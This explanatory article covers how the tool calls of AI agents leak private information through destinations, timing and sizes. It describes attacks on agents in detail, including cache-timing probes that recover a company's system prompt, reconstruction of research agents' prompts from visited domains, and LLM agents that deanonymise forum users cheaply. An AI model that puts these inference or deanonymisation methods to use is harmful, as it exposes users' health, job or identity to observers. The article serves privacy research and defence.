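# How much sensitive information leaks through the structure and timing of AI agents' tool queries

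## What an agent's tool calls show, and to whom

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using outside software, such as a search engine, website, company database or calendar. Each request the agent sends to this software, together with the reply, is a tool call. The ordered record of these calls is the agent's trace, and people other than the user hold parts of it. A search company logs the queries that reach its servers, an internet provider can see which servers a customer's machine connects to, and an employer may keep a record of everything its agents do.

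An agent's choice of tools, the order and timing of its calls, and its search terms all depend on what its user wants. An observer, meaning anyone who sees part of the trace, can therefore infer things about the user from the calls. This can work even if no name or account number appears anywhere. Encryption hides the wording of a call but not the fact that it took place. In security research, a side channel is a by-product of a system's operation, such as the timing or size of its messages, that reveals protected information. Most studies measuring how much agents leak this way, about a person or a company, date from 2025 and 2026.

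### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the values the tool accepts. When the user types a request, the model writes a call that names one tool and fills in its parameters, such as search words, dates or places. The program sends the call to the server that runs the tool, adds the reply to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another call. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 67,950 calls in 4,000 simulated tasks, about 17 per task.

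Many such calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. When the MCP team released the current version on 28 July, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In an MCP system, the user deals with a host application, which holds the conversation. The host creates clients, and each client connects to exactly one server, which offers tools. One design principle in the protocol's architecture description is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This limits what a tool provider receives, but the provider still needs the calls sent to it to do its work, and the principle does not limit what it can infer from them.

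In an example from the 2024 Model Context Protocol documentation, the client sends a message with the method "tools/call", the tool name "get_weather" and one parameter, the location New York. The server replies with text giving the current weather, 72°F and partly cloudy, and a flag that no error occurred. Besides the tool name, parameters and result in these messages, a call needs a destination, which is the server, website, page or collection it goes to. Whoever handles the exchange can also observe its time, the size of the request and the reply, and the call's place in the sequence, even though the messages don't contain this information.

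The metadata of a trace consists of the tool names and the order, number, time and size of the calls. Destination is best treated separately, as it is in *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026). The reason given there is that a company's agent that searches the oncology, immigration or HR-leave collection reveals the topic even if the query is empty. Duan and colleagues describe a trace more simply, as T = (c₁, …, cₙ), where each call cᵢ = (eᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) consists of an endpoint, a tool name with its documentation, the parameters and the result. The numbering preserves the order, but there is no symbol for time or size, so their findings about metadata do not cover timing.

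The July 2026 version of MCP made some of these fields easier for intermediaries to read. Every request sent over the web must now repeat its method and tool name in HTTP headers, the labelled lines at the top of a web request, so that a gateway can route the call without opening the body. A tool's developer can also mark a parameter for copying into a header. The Model Context Protocol page on tools gives a cloud region as its example and advises developers against marking passwords, keys or personal data, because intermediaries can read headers. An internet provider still can't read them if the connection is encrypted. The same version removed the session identifier that linked one client's calls. The credentials sent with requests to servers that require a login can still link them, as can handles, such as a shopping-basket number, that the server issues and the model passes back as a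 parameter.

### Who sees which part

The usual observers of an agent's tool calls don't have to break into anything. Researchers model them as semi-honest, meaning that they do their job correctly but also keep and analyse the data they handle. Mohammadi and colleagues list the tool provider, the network, the log of the agent's own software, other customers on shared machines, and auditors. Duan and colleagues distinguish a server that receives only its own calls from a gateway that relays all of them. Websites that an agent visits through a browser are also observers, because they receive behavioural data that an ordinary tool provider never gets.

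| Observer | Can see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Tool name, parameters, result, account, times and sizes, for calls to its own server | The conversation; calls to other servers |
| Network operator (internet provider, office or hotel network) | Destination in most cases; times, sizes, retries, number of connections | Tool name, parameters, result |
| Visited website | Pages the agent requests, words it enters, order and times; clicks and scrolling if it drives a browser | The conversation; visits to unrelated sites |
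| Gateway | Every call to every server, with parameters, results, order and times; all of a user's sessions if they carry one identity | The conversation; the model's reasoning |
| Log reader | Whatever the agent's software records, often tool names, errors and times without parameters or results | Fields that the log omits |
| Another customer sharing a cache | Delays in its own requests, which hint at whether someone recently sent the same opening text | Any call directly |

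The table omits the company that runs the model because it already has the conversation and doesn't need to infer anything from tool calls. Studies of traces generally treat the agent itself as trustworthy and examine what parties beyond it can learn.

How much a network operator can see of an agent's tool calls depends on TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. Rescorla (2026) states in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* that an eavesdropper can still analyse the length and timing of encrypted packets, most easily when only a small set of messages is possible. A tool server with a dozen functions may come close to this case. TLS offers optional padding to disguise lengths but no other specific defence. The site's name usually travels unencrypted at the start of a connection. A newer extension encrypts the name too, but Rescorla, Oku and colleagues warn in *TLS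 Encrypted Client Hello* that unencrypted address lookups and the server's IP address can still reveal the destination. If one company hosts many sites and the lookups are also encrypted, the eavesdropper may learn only which company hosts the site.

A customer who shares a cache with an agent can learn about its prompts from response times, without seeing the trace. Companies that serve language models store the computed state of a prompt's opening, so that the next request with the same opening gets its first word sooner. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes this difference in delay as a side channel, since a customer can use it to check whether a request shares its opening with a prompt already in the cache. Under heavy load, queues hide the difference. Agents' prompts suit this method because they begin with the same tool definitions each time and then grow, as *Governing the KV Cache*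 (2026) points out. But that paper also traces the largest share of matches between different customers to the fixed opening that all users of an application share. A rival could recover a company's instructions and list of tools from that opening. One user's growing history mostly speeds up that same user's next request, so outsiders learn nothing from it unless sessions are shared.

### Verbatim and inferential leakage

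Leakage is verbatim when a secret appears in an outgoing call word for word or in close paraphrase. It is inferential when an observer can work out a secret that doesn't appear in any call. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both but doesn't distinguish between them. In the verbatim example, an agent passes the user's high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes to a food recommender as parameters. In the inferential example, an agent looks up normal blood-pressure values and then asks for low-sodium recipes. The tool provider can guess that the user is managing hypertension, even though no illness appears in the parameters.

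In the following invented trace, a software engineer uses an agent for part of an evening. A filter replaces every name and account number in each tool call before it leaves the machine.

| Time | Destination | Tool | Parameters after redaction | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:04 | Employer's document store, employment contracts | search_documents | "non-compete clause [COMPANY]" | 6 KB |
| 21:05 | Legal search service | search | "non-compete enforceable software engineer [STATE]" | 48 KB |
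| 21:07 | Share-plan administrator | get_vesting_schedule | [ACCOUNT] | 2 KB |
| 21:11 | Companies register | check_company_name | [NAME] | 1 KB |
| 21:12 | Health insurance comparison site | get_quote | "self-employed, two adults, one child, from 1 March" | 30 KB |
| 21:16 | Calendar | find_free_time | "[PERSON], evenings only" | 1 KB |

The obvious guess from these six calls is that this person will resign and start a company around 1 March, possibly with a colleague, although this is not written in any of them. A checker that searches the outgoing text for the employer's name or the word "resign" would find nothing. The MCP documentation recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them. This is a sensible protection against verbatim leaks, but to a user approving these calls one at a time, each would look harmless.

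The guess may also be wrong, since the user could be an employment lawyer or could be helping a sibling. Its quality depends on which calls the observer can see. The insurance site's operator can tell that someone expects to be self-employed from March. The companies register receives a name check, which many people make out of curiosity. Only a gateway receives all six calls, unless several providers pool their records and succeed at linking, which means recognising that several traces come from the same user and reading them together.

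### What "content redacted" removes

The phrase covers two operations. Masking, as in the invented trace, replaces sensitive strings inside the parameters and leaves the other words in place. Logging software more often drops whole fields. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of its rules for AI systems, makes a tool's parameters and results opt-in, so the software records them only if a developer switches them on. It warns that both fields may contain sensitive information. It recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, the call's identifier and the tool's description and type. A failed call must also record its class of error. For searches in a document collection, the query text and the documents found are opt-in, but the collection's identifier is required wherever one applies and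 forms part of the record's title. Each record also has a start and an end time.

| Field | After masking of names | In a log without content | Encrypted, seen from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Stays | Stays, sometimes as a code | Mostly stays |
| Tool name | Stays | Stays | Hidden |
| Parameters | Names go, other words stay | Removed | Hidden |
| Result | Stays unless masked too | Removed | Hidden |
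| Time | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Size | Stays, slightly changed | No standard field for tool calls | Stays, unless padded |
| Order and number | Stay | Stay | Stay in part |

Results need as much care as parameters. In the weather example, the reply repeats the city, so masking "New York" only in the request still reveals it. Yao and colleagues describe a language-lookup tool that receives only the country code BR and replies "Portuguese", which confirms that the code means Brazil.

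OpenTelemetry's defaults would remove the parameters column from the invented trace. A reader of the log could still learn most of what happened, because it would show a search in one document collection, a vesting schedule, a company-name check and an insurance quote within a quarter of an hour. The collection might appear only as a code such as H7STPQYOND, which would hide its subject from a stranger but hardly from a colleague who knows the company's systems. The code also stays the same from one search to the next.

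### Prior guess, advantage and mutual information

An observer with no trace at all can still guess. The prior guess is the best guess that general knowledge allows, and the advantage is how much more often the observer is right with the trace than with the prior guess. Take a medical condition that 5% of users have. Someone who answers "no" for every user is right 95% of the time and has learned nothing about anybody. A success rate of 95% can thus be worthless. A rate of 26% can be informative if the prior guess succeeds 18% of the time, which is roughly what Duan and colleagues report for the complete trace of one task. (Mohammadi and colleagues use "inference advantage" for a different comparison, between all the calls an agent sent and only those whose results it used.)

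Advantage can be zero despite a leak when the secret is rare. If a trace raises the probability that an employee is about to leave from 1% to 20%, the observer's best guess is still that the employee will stay. That guess is right as often as it was without the trace, so the advantage is zero, although an employer would treat an employee with a 20% chance of leaving very differently from one with a 1% chance.

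Mutual information avoids this by counting, in bits, how far the observer's uncertainty falls. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a guess among k equally likely options, with error rate e and errors spread evenly over the wrong options, it is

I = log₂ k − H(e) − e·log₂(k−1), where H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1−e)·log₂(1−e).

The term log₂ k is the observer's initial uncertainty. H(e) is the remaining uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and e·log₂(k−1) is the remaining uncertainty about which other option is true when the guess is wrong. An observer who is right half the time gains no information if there are two options. With 16 options, the same success rate corresponds to a gain of 1.05 bits out of 4, and with 1,000 options, 3.98 bits out of nearly 10.

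Accuracy alone fixes only a range for the information leaked, and the formula with evenly spread errors gives the lower end because such errors are the least informative. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017), a study of attacks that identify websites from encrypted traffic, derives both ends. If only one other candidate remains whenever a guess is wrong, the last term disappears and the information rises to log₂ k − H(e). For 16 options and a guess that is right half the time, this gives 3 bits instead of 1.05.

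An attack can therefore fail on a trace that leaks a great deal. In the extreme case, an observer sorts users into two equal groups and is wrong every time. Reversing each answer would make them all correct, so the formula gives one full bit of leakage. More often, an attack fails because the attacker's model is weak, had too few examples to learn from or lacked a field such as time. A failed attack therefore sets no upper limit on the leakage. A successful attack, tested on enough users to rule out luck, does set a lower limit, because a guess computed from a trace cannot contain more information about the user than the trace does.

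In Duan and colleagues' study, an attacker that saw only metadata and call order was right 14.5% of the time, compared with 18% when it had no trace. An observer can always ignore the trace and use the guess it would have made without it, so a score below 18% suggests that the attacker used the evidence badly, though unusable outputs also counted as errors. The result doesn't establish how much information the metadata contained.

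### How clues add up

Single calls are usually weak evidence, and the danger lies in their combination. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Suppose that 1% of a firm's engineers are preparing to leave and found a company, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each of four calls in the invented trace (the legal search, the vesting schedule, the company-name check and the insurance quote) is five times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 5 for each of them:

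- one clue: 5 to 99, or 4.8%
- two clues: 25 to 99, or 20%
- three clues: 125 to 99, or 56%
- four clues: 625 to 99, or 86%

Each of the four calls is a weak clue, but together they let the observer turn a remote possibility into a confident guess. The observer's best answer changes from "no" to "yes" only at the third clue, so a test that counted only right answers would have shown no leak after the second.

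Suppose the agent made the legal search, got a poor result and tried three other wordings. The trace again has four suspicious calls, but the last three only repeat the first, so the odds stay at 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. Agents routinely repeat calls like this. The MCP documentation recommends that applications pass a tool's errors back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

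Independence can fail in less visible ways. A journalist writing about engineers turned founders might have an agent make all four calls for one article. The calls then have a common cause other than the secret, so multiplying by 5 for each one overstates the probability of the secret. With these numbers, the probability for a real trace would usually be between 5% and 86%. To estimate it, an observer needs to know how often all four calls appear together in the traces of people who are staying in their jobs.

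## What search logs and encrypted traffic revealed before agents

### Search logs without names

On 4 August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches that more than 650,000 of its customers had made over three months. The file was for researchers, and AOL had replaced every account name with a number. Each customer kept the same number throughout, so a reader could put together all of one person's searches in the file. AOL withdrew it within days, but people had already copied it, and copies still circulate.

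Reporters at The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her search queries. She had looked for businesses and services in Lilburn, a town of about 11,000 people, and for several people with the surname Arnold. The telephone directory listed 14 Arnolds in Lilburn, few enough to call one by one. Together, the two clues cut about 11,000 candidates to 14, a gain of 9.6 bits of information. This was still partly a verbatim leak, because her queries contained the surname and a filter for names would have caught it.

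Jones, Kumar and colleagues found in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (2007) that queries can reveal much about a user even after such filtering. They trained simple classifiers to predict a user's sex, age and location from a series of queries. Combining the three predictions gave a set of candidates 300 to 600 times smaller than chance would allow, a gain of 8 to 9 bits. In a log the size of AOL's, this would still leave one or two thousand people. The method remained accurate when the researchers deleted names and numbers or shortened the logs. An acquaintance who knew a few things that a person would probably search for could go even further and often pick out that person's queries.

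A publisher can also replace each word in a query log with a hash, a fixed code that can't be directly turned back into the word. Kumar, Novak and colleagues partly reversed this scheme with statistics in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*. A word always gets the same code, so common words have common codes, and words that people often use together have codes that often appear together. Someone with a readable log from elsewhere can match these patterns across the two logs to recover some of the words. The collection codes in an agent's log have the same weakness.

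### A few film ratings

In October 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It had removed all customer details except the ratings and their dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough to identify 68%.

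So few ratings are enough to identify someone because hardly any two people have rated the same set of films. If each known rating rules out a fraction δ of the remaining wrong records, about N(1 − δ)ᵐ of N wrong records are left after m ratings. With N = 500,000 and δ = 0.9, six ratings leave half a record on average, and a database ten times as large would require only one more rating. The algorithm scores every record by how well it matches what the attacker knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if that record's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Otherwise, it reports that the person is not in the data.

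The 99% figure comes from a simulated attack, in which Narayanan and Shmatikov took the attacker's knowledge from the records themselves and made it less exact. Their test with outside knowledge was much smaller. They compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix data and found two strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. One match relied mainly on the dates. One matched user's private ratings let them guess at political and religious views that the public ratings did not reveal.

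### Choices read from packet sizes

Unlike the readable records AOL and Netflix published, encrypted traffic shows an eavesdropper only the sizes, directions and times of packets. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) showed how much these can reveal, using a health-record service, a tax program, an investment site and three search engines. All of them exchange a message with the server at each small step a user takes. Each step offers only a few options, so an eavesdropper can try them all in advance and note the resulting sizes.

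The health service suggested illnesses while the user typed, so each letter returned a list of a particular size. After one letter, the eavesdropper could tell all letters apart except h and m. The second letter distinguished those two as well, unless the user had typed "ha" or "ma". Search engines leaked in the same way over encrypted Wi-Fi. The eavesdropper needed at most 27 attempts per letter, or 108 for a four-letter word, instead of over half a million. Menu choices also leaked. When a user looked for a doctor in one Indiana city, each of the 94 specialties produced a reply of a different size.

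The number of steps in the tax program also leaked information about income. US taxpayers lose some deductions above certain incomes, and the program asked further questions only of those who still qualified. A couple who claimed the deduction for student-loan interest got an extra page if their income was below $145,000. For a couple with two children, packet sizes also revealed whether they earned less than $110,000, more than $150,000 or something in between.

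The investment site displayed a customer's holdings as a pie chart. With three funds there were 79,401 possible charts, and hundreds of them produced image files of the same size. But the chart changed every day with the funds' prices, which are public, so the eavesdropper could discard any division of the money that did not fit the next day's size. In a simulated market, four days were usually enough to find the exact division. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2010), presenting the same work at a conference, reported that the number of remaining charts fell from about 800 to 80, then 8, and finally 1. It fell this quickly because each day's size, though weak evidence alone, was nearly independent of the previous day's.

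Padding the packets only partly reduced the leaks. When Chen and colleagues rounded every packet of the health service up to a multiple of 512 bytes, traffic grew by 32%, and an eavesdropper could still narrow the possible illnesses by a factor of 11 when the user chose one by mouse. In the tax program, rounding to 1,024 bytes reduced the number of distinguishable income ranges from 15 to 7. Coarser rounding did not reduce it further, because padding does not hide an extra page. Making all steps look alike would have increased traffic by 21,074%.

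Later researchers automated the search for such leaks and moved from single clicks to whole pages. Chapman and Evans (2011), in *Automated Black-Box Detection of Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, built a tool that repeatedly crawls an application and measures how well a classifier can tell its actions apart. *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* used 463,125 page loads recorded on ten websites in the winter of 2013–14, and its attack identified pages with 90% accuracy. Of the 22 encrypted sites that Chen and colleagues checked, 20 relied on RC4, a cipher that preserves message length exactly. Browsers have since dropped RC4, but TLS 1.3 still hides message lengths only if the sender adds padding.

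### Does website fingerprinting work outside the laboratory?

Tor is an anonymity network that passes a user's traffic through three volunteer relays. The first relay, the guard, has the user's address, and the last, the exit, contacts the website, so neither can link the user to the website. In website fingerprinting, an attacker tries to make that link from traffic on the user's side. The attacker visits chosen pages through Tor, records the number, direction and timing of the packets, trains a classifier on the recordings and applies it to a victim's traffic. By 2014 two research groups had reported success rates above 90% in distinguishing among 100 pages.

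Those experiments assumed a closed world, in which users visit only pages the classifier was trained on. In *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, the Tor Project compares this to people using Tor for a few censored pages and nothing else. In an open world, users can also visit other pages, and the classifier must recognise when a page is outside the set it was trained to identify.

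Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, tested how well these attacks work when the victim's circumstances differ from the attacker's. They used the homepages of 100 popular sites and changed one condition at a time.

| Difference between training and test | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second page starts loading half a second later | 77% | 10% |
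| The victim has an older version of the Tor browser | 76% | 16% |
| Training in Leuven, victim in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Training in Singapore, victim in New York | 76% | 69% |

Accuracy also fell over time because pages change, dropping below 50% in less than ten days. Even 9% accuracy is well above the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 pages, so the traffic still contained information, but an attacker relying on this classifier would misidentify about nine in ten visits.

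The base-rate objection is more fundamental because it applies even to accurate classifiers. Juarez and colleagues tested a classifier that monitored four pages among tens of thousands. It recognised 80% of visits to those four and wrongly flagged 2.6% of visits to other pages. If someone opens 30,000 pages once each, the classifier flags about 3 of the 4 monitored pages and 780 others, so about 0.4% of the flagged visits are to monitored pages. People visit popular pages more often than that. The four homepages made up 3.5% of visits in browsing records from paid volunteers, which raises the share of correct flags to 53%. For pages that account for 0.5% of visits, the same error rates give about 13%.

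Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, replaced the laboratory traffic with real traffic. They trained their classifier on an exit relay, where the destination's domain is visible, and kept updating it to keep it current. Accuracy was above 95% for five popular sites, below 80% for 25, and at most 60% for 100. They concluded that an attacker can probably monitor only a small set of sites. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, then released the first dataset of genuine Tor traffic for such tests, because there was evidence that synthetic traffic misrepresents real traffic.

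The latest reply, *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026), is more favourable to the attacker. It argues that training at an exit relay weakened the attack unnecessarily. An exit relay sees the domain but not the page, so it groups together pages whose traffic looks quite different, whereas an attacker can visit the pages of interest and label the recordings correctly. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang mixed recordings of their own visits with real users' traffic at a guard relay, over 800,000 recordings in all. When one visit in eleven was to a monitored page, their best attack detected 92% of the monitored visits, and 96% of the visits it flagged were in fact monitored.

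The attack therefore still works against real background traffic, but it can fail when visits to monitored pages are rare. The figures from Shadbeh and colleagues correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If only one visit in 1,000 went to a monitored page, roughly four in five alarms would be false. An attacker could reduce false alarms by requiring more certainty, which would miss more visits, or by checking alarms against another source, such as advertising or address-lookup records that show whether anyone visited the site at that moment. An attacker at a guard relay can also separate pages that load at the same time, because Tor assigns them to different circuits, while an internet provider sees them mixed together. The monitored visits in this test were automated, so it is unclear how well the attack recognises a real person's visit to a monitored page.

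### Encrypted databases

Of the earlier research, work on encrypted databases studies the setting closest to an agent's trace with all content hidden. A company encrypts its documents and stores them on someone else's server. To search for a word, the company sends a token, a code computed from the word with a secret key, and the server returns the encrypted documents that match. Whoever runs the server can't read the word or the documents but can see which documents are returned, which is called the access pattern.

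Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Access Pattern Disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, used that pattern to identify the words being searched for. Their attacker counts how many documents match both tokens in each pair, and uses similar, readable documents to estimate how often each pair of words occurs together. It then looks for the assignment of words to tokens that best matches the counts to the estimates. On a collection of emails from the company Enron, this recovered most of the queries. Cash, Grubbs and colleagues (2015), in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption*, found that the attack worked well only if the server already knew almost all the documents. A server that knows that much can identify words more easily by counting results. Among the 500 most frequent words in the Enron emails, 63% occurred in a number of documents that no other word shared. The count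 alone identifies such a word, and the words found this way help to identify the rest.

*Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (2016), by Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues, describes an attacker who knows none of the data in advance, unlike the earlier attackers, who knew a lot about it. The attacker is the server, which answers range queries, such as all patients aged between 30 and 45, and knows only how the queries are distributed. If values run from 1 to N and every range is equally likely, a record with value v lies in v(N + 1 − v) of the N(N + 1)/2 possible ranges. For N = 100, a record with value 50 appears in 50.5% of replies, one with value 20 in 32.1% and one with value 1 in 2%. The server can therefore infer a value from how often it returns the record. The values 20 and 81 have the same frequency, but the server can also see which records tend to be returned together,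 and the only thing it then can't determine is which end of the scale is high and which is low.

A full reconstruction takes about N⁴ queries, or 100 million for N = 100, because the frequencies of neighbouring values near the middle of the scale differ by only on the order of 1/N², and random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries. The same order of magnitude suffices if the server sees only how many records each reply contains, so private retrieval, which conceals which records the server touches, does not help unless it also hides the number of records. Estimating an approximate age takes far fewer queries, but the attack depends on knowing how users pick their ranges, and real users do not pick them at random.

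### Language models as investigators

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify people without the table of ratings that Narayanan and Shmatikov needed or the time that reporters needed to find the AOL customer. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and account handles. An agent with web search identified 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. They also tested this approach on partially redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

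A larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among 89,000 on Hacker News, using a fixed sequence of steps. A model extracts facts about each person from free text, a search by similarity of meaning returns the 100 closest candidates, a cheap model picks one, and a stronger model checks the choice and states its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were right, the method found 45% of the owners. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The last comparison somewhat favors the language models, because the adapted method was limited to 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, while the models could use anything in the text.

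At 90% precision, the share of owners found fell only moderately as the number of candidates grew, from 68% among 1,000 accounts to 55% among 89,000. Matching became much easier with more clues. When Lermen and colleagues split the posts of Reddit users between film forums, they could rejoin 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The success rates on Hacker News are less reliable than the estimate of cost per profile. They are probably too high for the average pseudonymous user, because people who link their forum account to LinkedIn are easier to identify than people who try to hide.

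### From web users to agents

An agent leaves more clues per request than most of the people in these studies did, because it makes many calls where a person might have typed a query or two. But those calls are often related, so the tax program is a better comparison than the four days of pie charts, which were nearly independent clues. An agent also chooses its next step based on the last reply. If it stops after learning that its user doesn't qualify for something, an observer who can't read the reply can still infer it from the shorter trace.

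Agents may also be more regular than people. They have no typing rhythm and don't break off to browse something unrelated, and an attacker can run the same agent thousands of times to collect labelled examples, as Shadbeh and colleagues did with web pages. But a language model can choose different calls for the same request, and a software update could make an attacker's recordings out of date, as changes to web pages did for Juarez and colleagues. An agent that makes several calls at once also mixes their traffic together, which makes it harder to separate, as when a person loads a second tab.

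The number of candidates is often smaller for agents. A company's agent with a dozen tools comes close to a closed world, which is otherwise rare. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) deals with a similar case, sites that exist only inside Tor. Fingerprinting these sites is more practical because an attacker can tell connections to them apart from other Tor traffic, and there are far fewer of them than there are sites on the whole web. After recognising an agent's tool, however, the attacker still has to infer the user's purpose, and there the base-rate problem returns in full, since few of the people who look up a vesting schedule are about to resign.

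Language models make that step easier. Chen and colleagues had to study tax rules to learn what an extra page meant, and they left many deductions unexamined because none of them was a tax expert. A model can supply such knowledge for most subjects. At $1 to $4 per profile, investigating a million users would cost millions of dollars, but an observer can first sort traces with a cheaper method and pay to investigate only the promising ones. Some of the clues that identify people online are weaker in a trace, because an agent writes queries in its own style and not with its user's spelling and phrasing. A tool provider whose customers log in doesn't need those clues, because it already knows who the user is and only has to work out what the user wants.

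## What the list of visited sites reveals

An internet provider knows who its customer is, as does a tool provider whose customers log in. If the customer runs an AI agent at home, the internet provider can also see the names of most sites the agent visits. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2026) tests how well an observer can infer the user's request from such a list, and facts about the user from a week of such lists. It studies research agents, which answer a question by searching the web, reading many pages and writing a report.

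An agent visits 70 to 140 domains (site names such as en.wikipedia.org) for a single request. The attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a prompt, and up to 19 of 32 personal traits from a week of traces. The preprint, the abstract for the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, and the abstract of a presentation by Jeong and colleagues at ICML, a machine-learning conference, give the same headline figures.

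An agent visits so many sites because it splits the question up. GPT Researcher, the open-source agent behind the main results, turns a request into sub-questions, searches for each one, reads the results and then asks further questions. It visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per request, and about twice as many pages. The figure of 140 seems to come from another agent, AutoGen, whose traces averaged 144 domains and 174 web addresses. Those averages may cover one request or the 21 to 35 requests in a simulated user's week. The researchers told AutoGen to open at least five pages per request, so 174 addresses would fit a week better. About 70 domains is the safer figure for one request, and that is still far more than most people would visit to answer the same question by hand.

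The attack works only if the agent browses from the user's own machine or network. When a user sends a question to a service such as OpenAI's Deep Research, OpenAI's servers visit the sites, and the user's internet provider sees only a connection to OpenAI. Some people and companies run agents locally to keep their questions from an AI company, but this exposes the list of sites to their internet provider, or to whoever runs their VPN, web proxy or office firewall.

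### How site names stay visible under encryption

Even when the connection is encrypted, the site's identity can leak in three places. The user's machine first sends the site's name, traditionally in plain text, to a DNS resolver, which returns the site's numerical IP address. The machine then opens a TLS connection, and its first message contains the site's name in a field called the server name indication (SNI). The server may host many sites, so it needs the name to select the right certificate. Every packet also carries the server's IP address so that the network can deliver it.

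Encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the internet provider, but not from the company that runs the resolver, and it leaves the SNI readable. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a TLS extension, hides the SNI. The user's machine encrypts its real first message and wraps it in an outer one with a harmless name, which many sites at the same hosting company can share. ECH became a published internet specification in March 2026. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine gets the encryption key through DNS, so the protection also depends on private lookups. The site must also publish a key, and the agent's web software must support ECH.

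| Protection | Name in the DNS lookup | Name in the TLS handshake | IP address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TLS | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| TLS and encrypted DNS | Only the resolver sees it | Visible | Visible |
| TLS, encrypted DNS and ECH | Only the resolver sees it | Hidden | Visible |

*More Space, Less Privacy?*, a 2026 measurement study, identified 72% of 520,000 websites over IPv4, the older address system, and 68% over IPv6 from destination IP addresses alone. These figures come from a summary by Lantern, which develops software for getting around internet censorship. Sharing an address with other sites hides a site only partly, because a page usually loads images and scripts from several servers and the combination of addresses can be distinctive.

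At that rate, an observer could still name about 50 of 70 visited sites. That may well be enough for Jeong and colleagues' attack, which worked almost as well with only 60% of the domains. The comparison is rough, because the 72% figure counts each website once, however often people visit it, and the sites that stayed hidden would mostly be those that share servers with many others. Jeong and colleagues describe their attack as using IP addresses and timings, but the lists they gave it contained domain names. Nobody has yet shown how well it works on IP addresses alone.

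### From a list of sites back to a prompt

The attacker needs examples to learn from, which it can make without the victim. It gives questions from a public collection to the same kind of agent and records the domains the agent visits. It then removes well-known advertising and analytics services from the lists and ignores packets under 7 kilobytes, which rarely belong to a page the agent selected to read. Each example pairs a question with its cleaned list of domains.

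In the attack, Jeong and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o five such examples, followed by a new list whose question it had not seen, and asked for the most plausible original prompt. In one example, the list includes africageographic.com, a travel site and a language-learning site, and the question is about traditional Swahili dishes and their ingredients. A human reader would probably guess East Africa from that list but would be unlikely to guess that the question was about food.

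The 163 questions came from three collections that NIST, the US standards institute, had issued for testing search engines. The researchers kept 20 from each collection for the test. A second model rated every reconstructed prompt from 0 to 1 on four points: its purpose, the type of source it calls for, the meaning of its main terms and how specific its entities are.

| Agent and question collection | Purpose | Type of source | Meaning | Entities |
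|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, Session 2014 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT Researcher, FedWeb 2013 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT Researcher, Dynamic Domain 2016 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| AutoGen, Session 2014 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Browser-Use, Session 2014 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

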